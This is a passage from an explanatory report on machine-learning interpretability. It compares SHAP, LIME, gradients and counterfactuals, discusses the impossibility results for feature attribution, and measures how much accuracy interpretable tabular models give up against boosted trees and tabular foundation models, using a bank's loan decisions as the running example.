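For the two-word review, v is the classifier's output for the words present. The word "not" changes the output by −0.20 if it comes first and by +0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. The word "bad" changes it by −0.40 or +0.50, an average of 0.05. These are the same scores as in the equally weighted LIME fit, but here they are added to 0.50, the output for the empty text, so the total is exactly 0.80. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed more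 generally that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and uses a particular set of weights, which are largest for copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched on.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output, absent features get a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem only settles how to divide the output once somebody has chosen v, and there is more than one reasonable choice, although people often cite the theorem as the reason to prefer SHAP. The bank's 23 features have 2^23, or 8.4 million, subsets, so software that computes Shapley values has to sample them or use the model's structure.

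### A feature and its exact copy

Most models of tabular data can't run when a feature is missing, so the software must fill in a value for it. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the average output over cases that match the known features. This preserves correlations in the data but is hard to compute, so they approximated it by varying the unknown features independently of the known ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a small example to show how much this choice matters.

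The model takes two features, x1 and x2, and outputs x1, ignoring x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1. Its average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| What is known | Expected output, varying features independently | Expected output, respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
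| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x2 alone is known. There, x1 could still be 0 or 1 if the features vary independently, but it must also be 1 if the calculation accounts for the correlation.

If the calculation varies the features independently, x1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes before or after x2, so its Shapley value is 0.5 and x2's is 0. If the calculation accounts for the correlation, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

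Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The values 0.5 and 0 show how the model's output responds when somebody changes one input and leaves the other alone. The values 0.25 and 0.25 show how much each feature helps an observer guess the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's model refused a loan should get the independent version, while a biologist looking for genes behind a disease should get the version that accounts for correlations.

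One study compared Shapley values that treat features as independent with Shapley values that respect correlations, using credit and genetic data. On records from the lender LendingClub, it ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value and replaced the highest-ranked ones with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent version. This result was nearly guaranteed because, in a linear model like the one used, a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average. The genetic test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The values that respect correlations identified more of the 40, because they spread credit across each group of correlated genes, while the fitted model tended to use only one gene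 from the group.

Spreading credit among correlated features can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and the index still received credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. This could help an auditor who suspects that a lender's model is using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, but in a refusal letter it would give the applicant a reason the model never used.

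Janzing and colleagues go further and argue that the independent version is always the right one for explaining an algorithm, since the inputs cause the output regardless of how they are related in the world. But varying features independently means running the model on cases that can't occur, such as (0, 1) in the example. A second model that outputs x2 instead of x1 would make the same prediction for every real case, yet its independent Shapley values are 0 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0. Both models fit the training data equally well, so the explanation depends on which one training happens to produce.

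*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they largely duplicate one another. The theorem concerns models in the same *Rashomon set*, the models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. The two models above belong to one such set and illustrate the conflict. A ranking faithful to each model has to put x1 first for one and x2 first for the other, so it can reverse whenever the bank retrains. A ranking that always puts x1 first is stable but wrong about one of the models. The remaining option is to leave x1 and x2 unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

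*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead. This works in the example because x1 and x2 together get 0.5 from both calculations and for both models. The bank could write in its letter that the number of accounts, including the number of satisfactory ones, raised the predicted risk by a certain amount. It would no longer attribute the increase to one of the two counts, which the data couldn't have supported anyway.

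### Gradients and saliency maps

A *saliency map* shows which pixels of an image a network's output is most sensitive to. A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so software can calculate the slope of the output with respect to every pixel, ∂f/∂x_i. It does this in one backward pass through the network, using the same calculus as training. The map shows pixels with steep slopes as bright. The bank can't use this method on its ensemble of decision trees, because a tree's output is flat between splits, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

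A slope is only accurate for tiny changes. Suppose a model's output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although the output would be much lower if x were 0. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by choosing a baseline x′, often a black image, and collecting slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

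In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the difference in output between the baseline and the input. The scores always add up to this difference, like Shapley values, but they depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero, however much it affects the network's output. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the slopes over many noisy copies of the image to get a less speckled map.

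Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. Such a map may accurately show which pixels matter, and it could pass tests that remove those pixels or randomise the network's weights, but it doesn't explain why the answer was "husky" and not "flute".

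### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example: "The bank would have approved your application if your external risk estimate had been 73 instead of 68." To find one, software looks for the smallest change v that makes the decision different:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

where c is the model's yes-or-no decision. The method needs no surrogate and no scores, only the ability to run the model. It does need a measure of distance, which somebody has to choose. If five points on the risk estimate count as a smaller change than two extra accounts, the letter will mention the estimate, and with a different scale it will mention the accounts.

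For the model with the copied feature, the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) is (0, 1). This is correct about the model but doesn't help a real applicant, who can't change one feature without the other. Software is also rarely guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that working systems use search shortcuts, which find some nearby input with a different decision but may miss a nearer one.

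### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant, so every real explanation must be wrong somewhere. The inventors of the best-known methods accept most of this argument. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, which is why LIME only aims to be faithful near the prediction it explains. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Rudin's conclusion follows from her definition of an explanation as a separate model, such as a global surrogate, that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour.

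But an explanation can also answer a narrower question, and then it can be exactly right without being able to replace the model. For example, "changing x2 alone never changes the output" is true of the model that outputs x1, but nobody could use it to make predictions. The nearest counterfactual is another example, provided the software has actually found the nearest one. A third is a rule such as "the model refuses everyone with a risk estimate below 60 and more than three late payments". Researchers call this kind of rule an *anchor*. A perfect anchor has no exceptions, though it may cover only 2% of applicants and leave the model's decisions about the rest unexplained.

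It is hard to verify that an explanation of a complicated model is exact. If a bank tests a rule on 1,000 random applicants and finds no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions could still be around 0.3%. An exact explanation can also lack the information a person wants. For example, a refused applicant who wants to know what to change can't learn that from exact Shapley values.

Rudin adds that a surrogate which agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that people can't trust explanations if a tenth of them are incorrect. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because the bank can run both models on each applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree.

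In other respects, the 90% figure overstates how good the explanations are. Suppose the bank refuses 10% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everybody then agrees with the ensemble 90% of the time but is wrong about every refused applicant. Two models can also agree for different reasons, which is Rudin's point about ProPublica. In the example with the copied feature, a surrogate that outputs x2 agrees with the model in every real case but always names the wrong feature. The rate of disagreement is therefore a minimum for the share of wrong explanations, and the true share could be anything above it.

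*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* similarly objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is fair for LIME. But a counterfactual can be tested on the model itself, because the applicant can ask the bank to rerun the model with an estimate of 73 and check whether the result matches the letter.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't expect the raw scores to match, since LIME's coefficients and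 Shapley values are different quantities. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, the two methods in 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, the methods' agreement on which word held each of the top 11 positions was mostly below 10%. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored large patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

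For COMPAS, agreement was higher on one of the measures, the share of the top five features that two methods have in common. But COMPAS has only seven features, so any two sets of five must share at least three. Two methods that picked five features at random would have 71% of them in common on average.

Many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, not because one of them is wrong. If a linear model lowers the risk score by 2 points for every extra year of age, the gradient for age is −2. But for a defendant of exactly average age, the Shapley value for age is 0, because in a linear model with independently varied features it equals the weight times the distance from the average. Changing this defendant's age would change the score, but age doesn't explain why the score differs from the average. In line with this, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain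 gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with integrated gradients, which measures contributions relative to a baseline.

How people choose between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants picked SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input, another gradient-based method, in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Of the 14 people who answered a question about their everyday work, 12 described arbitrary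 rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, and 2 suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's summary reports the 12 as 86% of responses.

### What an attribution can't tell you

A refused applicant who reads that a low risk estimate added 25 points to the predicted risk will probably conclude that raising the estimate would lower the risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

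- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over a baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

A model with a single feature shows the problem with these properties. If the applicant's predicted risk is 60% and the average is 40%, completeness requires the feature's score to be +20 points. The score would be the same whether the risk rises, falls or stays flat as the feature increases around this applicant's value. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both, because one can change the model's predictions far from the applicant until the averages produce that score.

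Now suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models that fall, and specificity the guaranteed rate for models that rise. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every possible way of reading the score. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the case, and some of the baseline data must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within the neighbourhood with a differently shaped function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them attributions do reveal the slope.

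The guarantee is also a worst-case one, meaning that some network will mislead the reader, but a network trained on real data might not. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict what happens when a feature moves by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. This is strong evidence against reading SHAP scores as advice, at least for neural networks, but it doesn't show that the scores misdescribe how a prediction differs from the average.

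Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly instead. The bank can find out the risk at an estimate of 73 by changing the number and running the model once. More open-ended questions take more runs: if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a 90% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1% on the output from any of ten pixels in a watermark takes about 20,000. That is practical for most models, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together.

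### When a local explanation is informative

A tree ensemble consists of flat steps, so it doesn't strictly meet the second assumption in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Günther and colleagues also cover trees in an analysis first released in 2025. They assume the applicant already knows the decision and something about the model, such as that it is some kind of decision tree. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other cases that this knowledge left possible, which is a low bar.

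| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | the slope is limited and can't change quickly either |
| SHAP, varying features independently | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
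| Perfect anchor | – | the model is a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth or any differentiable function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | the model is a tree of any depth or any differentiable function |

The reason is similar in each case. A very deep tree can change its output within a tiny region, so it can match any explanation at one point and still predict anything elsewhere. A perfect anchor and the nearest counterfactual do limit the tree's predictions at other points, because each covers a whole region. If the nearest applicant with a different decision has an estimate of 73, anyone closer than that gets the original applicant's decision.

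SHAP is uninformative even for an additive model built from trees of any depth. It recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but a feature's contribution at one value doesn't limit its contribution at any other. SHAP is also uninformative for some very simple models when one feature is an exact copy of another, because the scores then depend on cases that never occur. Collecting explanations for any finite number of applicants doesn't help either.

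Günther and colleagues suspect that only models that are already simple allow useful local explanations for every case. This comes close to Rudin's position, but they still consider post-hoc methods reasonable for debugging and exploring data, where a misleading hint does little harm. Their standard is strict, because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A doctor or loan officer might reasonably expect a model to behave similarly for similar people, but their standard excludes reasoning that is only likely to be right.

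Real models have limits on their complexity, but these can be too loose to help. An ensemble of 300 trees, each four questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree at most 1,200 questions deep. SHAP is therefore informative about the ensemble by the formal definition, but the proof guarantees a difference only on samples of about 2^1,200 applicants. These results apply to honest explanations, but people who want to hide what a model does can also manipulate its explanations.

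Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing the explanation with other information, such as how stable the model is around the case. If the bank tells an applicant that an estimate of 73 would have led to approval, it could also check whether 74 and 75 would, and whether opening another account in the meantime would change the answer.

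## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

A bank that finds post-hoc explanations too weak for its refusal letters can replace its ensemble with an interpretable model. Whether it should depends on how many more mistakes the new model makes. Some researchers find almost no difference in accuracy, but on one current leaderboard the best-known additive model scores below the top black box on nearly every dataset. Most of this disagreement comes from which models people compare and how they measure the difference.

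### One gap, several percentages

The *accuracy gap* is the difference in predictive performance between the best black box and the best interpretable model on the same data. Researchers measure performance in several ways. A common one is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged borrowers who really default) with recall (the share of defaulters whom the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

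Suppose the bank's ensemble has an F1 score of 0.84 and its best interpretable model has 0.80. The absolute gap is 0.04, and the relative gap is 0.04 / 0.84 = 4.8%.

If each model's precision also equals its recall, then out of 1,000 defaulters the ensemble catches 840 and misses 160, and it wrongly flags 160 people who would have repaid. The interpretable model misses 200 and wrongly flags 200. It therefore makes 25% more mistakes than the ensemble, and switching to the ensemble would remove 20% of the interpretable model's mistakes. A study that reports a gap of 5% and another that reports 20% may have found the same difference in performance.

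### Rudin's reasons to expect little loss

Rudin expects a small accuracy gap when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. A feature such as the number of late payments summarises years of account history, which leaves less for a complicated model to learn. She writes that after preprocessing there is often no significant difference between neural networks or boosted trees and much simpler models such as logistic regression. Rudin and colleagues add that logistic regression is often difficult to beat on tabular data.

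They make an exception for very small models, writing that there is "almost always" a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity but no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A five-line scorecard that is less accurate than an ensemble would therefore not refute their claim, because a longer model might match the ensemble's accuracy and still be readable.

Rudin's other reason, which she also gave against DARPA's chart, is that readable models help people repair their data. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, records of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, and the most accurate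 models the team found were sparse.

This is one project, described by a participant who doesn't say how large the improvements were. It also supports a weaker conclusion than hers, because once a readable model has helped a team repair its data, the team can train a black box on the repaired data and deploy that instead. The New York team apparently gained nothing by doing so, but another team might.

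### Many good models

A more theoretical argument predicts that an accurate simple model exists before anyone has found it. It relies on the size of the Rashomon set. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it for a class of models F and a margin θ (theta) as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

where the errors are those on the training data. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

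*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model with similar accuracy exists. For example, suppose a scoring model's best weights are 2.83, 1.21 and −3.64, and the Rashomon set includes every model whose weights are each within 0.5 of these. Rounding the weights to 3, 1 and −4 changes each by less than 0.5, so the rounded model is also in the set. If the set were much smaller, the rounded model might fall outside it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the general result that if the good models fill a large enough ball in the space of all models, the ball also contains a model from a simpler class.

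The next question is why the set should be large in practice, and Semenova and colleagues' answer is noise. Whether someone is rearrested within two years depends partly on events that no database contains, such as whether the person finds a job. The argument has four steps:

1. Noise in the labels makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
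3. An analyst notices this during validation and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good, so an even simpler one may be among them.

The first step is a theorem by Semenova and colleagues: when random errors flip each label with probability ρ (rho), the variance of a model's loss always grows with ρ, as long as ρ is below one half. A model that is wrong with probability e has a loss of 1 or 0 on each case, and the variance of that loss is e(1 − e). Flipping labels changes the error rate to e + ρ(1 − 2e). For a model with 10% errors, a flip rate of 20% raises the error rate to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues also extend the result to noise that affects some groups more than others.

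For the second step, they prove an upper bound on how much worse a good model can do on new data than on the training data. The bound's main term is

√( 2σ² / n × ln(|R| / δ) )

Here σ² is the largest loss variance among the good models, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of good models and δ is the probability that the bound fails. More noise means a larger σ² and a looser bound. When they added noise to four real datasets to test the third step, cross-validation selected shallower trees. For the fourth step, they found that simpler model classes had larger Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, and they proved this for decision trees under some assumptions.

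The argument still allows a gap of up to θ between the simple model and the best one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* also states two conditions: there has to be enough noise, and the simpler class has to be able to approximate the complicated one. The second condition is hard to check without finding the simple model, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The Rashomon ratio is also hard to measure, so *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* suggests checking whether many different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, as an indirect sign.

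Noise also matters less as data accumulate. The term above shrinks with the square root of n, so it is about a tenth as large for a lender with 100 times as many records, who then has much less reason to prefer shallow trees. Modelers can also handle noise without choosing a simpler class. A random forest, for example, averages hundreds of trees, which makes its predictions more stable but doesn't make the model readable. So the theory explains why simple models do well on noisy data, but it doesn't show that black boxes do badly there.

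### Ninety datasets and a limit of seven

One comparison measured the accuracy gap on 90 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Its interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. This limit comes from a well-known estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer. Trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements also counted as black boxes.

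The best black box had a higher F1 score than the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). The gap was small on most datasets, but the black box won by a very large margin on a few, and the interpretable model won by a wide margin on a few others. An average over all 90 would hide these differences, and a bank needs to know which kind of dataset it has.

The seven-leaf limit probably explains some of the very large gaps. Suppose the outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of five conditions hold. A tree needs 32 leaves to represent this rule, so no tree with seven leaves can come close, although the rule fits in a sentence. The collection contained simulated datasets as well as real ones, and some of the simulated ones may follow rules like this.

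The researchers also looked for properties of a dataset that predict its gap. Gaps were larger where no straight boundary separates the two outcomes, and smaller where the data contained more noise. Noise hurt both kinds of model but hurt the black boxes more, which fits the Rashomon argument. (Strangely, the published guidelines recommend trying black boxes when the level of noise is high.)

The study also used surrogate models as the final predictors. On average, these were slightly more accurate than small models trained on the true labels, and the improvement came from the datasets where the black box was more accurate. This may be because the black box smooths out mislabelled cases, so the small model learns from cleaner examples. A bank could therefore train a surrogate on a black box's predictions and then discard the black box. Whether the surrogate matched the black box would no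 longer matter, because the surrogate would be making the decisions.

These results need some caution because the researchers picked the best model in each category by its score on the test data. Suppose several models are all right 80% of the time and the test set has 100 cases. Each measured accuracy then varies by about 4 points by chance. If the models' errors were independent, the best of three would average 83.4% and the best of six 85.1%. In practice models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it always favours the category with more entries. Each dataset had three interpretable models and between three and six black boxes. There were five types of surrogate to choose from, so part of the surrogates' small advantage may be luck.

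Sorting datasets by which model scored higher adds to the problem. The datasets where the black box scored higher include some where the directly trained small model scored low on the test set by chance. A surrogate trained on the same data would look better on those datasets even if it had no real advantage.

### Stronger interpretable models

Additive models are also interpretable, but they are more flexible than small trees and seven-term regressions and usually predict better. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They used 68,500 training runs to search for good settings, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

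"No strict trade-off" means only that a more interpretable model doesn't have to be less accurate, and a single good additive model is enough to show that. Black boxes can still be more accurate on average, so the claim is compatible with their small lead in Selbæk and Hammer's comparison.

Billa and colleagues covered far more data, with 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and 79 classification datasets, where it is yes or no. But their study has no black-box baseline, so it can't measure the accuracy gap. All 16 entries are methods they class as interpretable, and four methods count twice because they handle both kinds of task. The study does help explain why other people's measurements differ.

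On the regression datasets, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and linear models did worst. Using linear regression to represent interpretable models therefore overstates the accuracy gap on such data. On the classification datasets, explainable boosting was only slightly ahead, and the results of most other methods overlapped too much for a stable ranking. For classification, the choice of interpretable model matters less on average, but nobody can say in advance which one will suit a particular dataset.

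### Tabular foundation models raise the bar

The black boxes have also improved. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial tables before it receives the user's data. The bank gives it the records of past borrowers together with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. Even a small one, such as the model that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents, has about 29 million parameters, too many for a person to read. Its prediction also depends on all the past records it receives.

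The main leaderboard for such models is TabArena, for which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, tiny datasets, tables derived from images, and tasks whose outcomes nobody would want to predict. The models they tested include the explainable boosting machine, with a range of settings supplied by its developers.

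TabArena rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. The scale gives a random forest with default settings 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means an expected 10 wins for every loss. The leaderboard also reports *improvability*, which is how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset is, as an average percentage. It is the same kind of number as the 20% in the F1 example. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the standings of October 2026, which include these entries:

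| Model | Elo | Expected wins against explainable boosting | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 19% | 28.0% |
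| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

(The expected wins follow from the Elo scores. The boosted trees, explainable boosting machine and linear model are tuned ensembles.)

Explainable boosting ranks 58th of 99 entries. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten methods were all either tabular foundation models or heavily optimised systems that combine many models. The result for linear models is hard to reconcile with the claim that logistic regression is difficult to beat, at least when nobody prepares the data by hand.

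Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. The improvability figures, which give a better idea of the margins, imply that explainable boosting makes roughly 4% more error than LightGBM and 20% more than Kumo-Tabular. If a bank's additive model had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM would have about 0.904 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.917. This conversion is rough because the averages mix different measures of error. For comparison, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets.

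Rudin's expectation was therefore nearly right for the boosted trees of 2018, but the gap has since grown because the black boxes improved. As recently as 2025, when Erickson and colleagues launched the leaderboard, foundation models led only on small datasets, and LightGBM was among the top three on the full benchmark.

The gap also depends on the task. Based on their Elo scores, explainable boosting is expected to beat LightGBM 34% of the time on TabArena's classification datasets but only 11% of the time on its regression datasets. The regression figure is uncertain because there are only 13 such datasets. Explainable boosting falls further behind boosted trees on regression even though Billa and colleagues found that it stands out among interpretable methods there.

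Several features of the benchmark affect how far a bank should rely on it:

- TabArena splits its data at random. A bank trains on past borrowers and predicts future ones. On BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes splits by time and by group, the top model's lead over LightGBM is about half as large in Elo points (279 instead of 547). Explainable boosting isn't among the methods listed there.
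- Even with default settings, TabArena's explainable boosting entry averages models trained on eight overlapping portions of the data. Averaging their log-odds gives another additive model, but possibly one with many more pairs to read. Averaging their probabilities gives a model that is no longer additive. The entry is therefore probably less readable than the one a bank would want to print.
- Some of TabArena's founders also develop models that compete on it, including TabPFN, which they disclose.

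### Turning a foundation model into an additive one

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, try to transfer some of this accuracy to a readable model. Their method, TabDistill, is more selective than ordinary surrogate training because it takes only feature combinations from TabPFN. It applies TabPFN to a dataset and uses a post-hoc method to find which features TabPFN combines in each case. It then adds the most frequent combinations as extra terms to an explainable boosting machine, which learns the shape of every term from the real labels.

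This is a good use for a post-hoc explanation because a wrong explanation does little harm. A badly chosen combination wastes a term and may reduce accuracy somewhat, but readers can still see exactly what the final model adds up.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 features. They compared nine ways of choosing combinations, seven of them variants of their own approach. When ranked by average error on regression tasks, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52, compared with 4.64 for the explainable boosting machine's usual search for pairs. In a separate comparison of six models on small regression datasets, the average rank was 1.63 for TabPFN, 2.26 for explainable boosting with four TabDistill combinations and 3.30 for XGBoost.

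An additive model beat XGBoost here, although it trails XGBoost on TabArena. The small datasets are a likely reason, since they give XGBoost less data to learn from and few features to combine. Ranks also don't show how much of TabPFN's advantage the additive model recovered. The more accurate model may also be harder to read, because TabDistill can select combinations of three features, which no single heatmap can display. The selection isn't very stable either. When Jia and colleagues chose the eight combinations using 100 cases instead of 500, only 60% of them stayed the same.

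### Why the verdicts conflict

Imagine that a lender has five models for the same data, with these invented F1 scores: 0.78 for a short scorecard, 0.82 for an additive model, 0.83 for boosted trees, 0.85 for a foundation model and 0.83 for a neural network that presents a separate linear formula for each applicant. The relative gap depends on which two the lender compares:

| Model counted as interpretable | Gap to boosted trees | Gap to the foundation model |
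|---|---|---|
| Short scorecard | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Additive model | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Network with a formula for each applicant | 0% | 2.4% |

All six numbers are correct. The 90-dataset comparison resembles the first row because of its limit of seven elements, and Kruschel and colleagues' study resembles the second. The field moved roughly from left to right across the columns between 2018 and 2026.

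The last row depends on a looser definition of "interpretable". *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2024) trains a deep network that computes a new set of linear weights for every case. Multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the results gives the prediction exactly, and the paper reports accuracy comparable to that of leading black boxes. But if the applicant's risk estimate rises from 68 to 75, the network computes new weights, and nobody can follow how it chooses them. By the definition used for scorecards and additive models, it is therefore a black box with a readable final layer. On a simple two-feature test dataset, the formula computed for one case classified 84% of its 10 nearest neighbours correctly and 77% of the nearest 200.

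Testing on fixed data causes a different kind of disagreement, because it leaves out the repairs that Rudin has in mind. TabArena has a version of this problem. It tests models without feature engineering (constructing better features from the existing ones), and Erickson and colleagues write that feature engineering could change the ranking. A linear model would probably gain the most, since it can't construct useful combinations of features on its own.

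A fair test of Rudin's claim would give two teams the same raw records and the same amount of time, let only one of them use black boxes, and compare their final models on new cases. None of these benchmarks works this way, and the New York project had no second team. The benchmarks measure how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on fixed data. If Rudin is right about the value of interpretation, that overestimates the loss when a team can keep improving its data.

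A bank can measure the accuracy gap on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying additive models and then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each stage. In 2026 the final stage should include a tabular foundation model, because stopping at boosted trees could make the gap look much smaller than it is.

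### Images

The short models that work on tables can't seriously compete with neural networks on photographs, and Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage there. They argue that networks with readable parts, such as concept bottlenecks and prototypes, can match ordinary networks in accuracy. A small gap is less surprising in this comparison because both kinds of network learn their own features from the pixels. However, only the last part of the more interpretable network is readable.

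## What people and the law need from an explanation

A bank may lose some accuracy by using an interpretable model, and the loss is only worth accepting if people can do something better with a model they can read. Researchers have tested this by asking people to guess a model's output, catch its mistakes or work out how to change a loan application. Readable models help with only some of these tasks. The explanations that laws require aren't always the ones a refused applicant would find useful.

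### Apartment prices and visible coefficients

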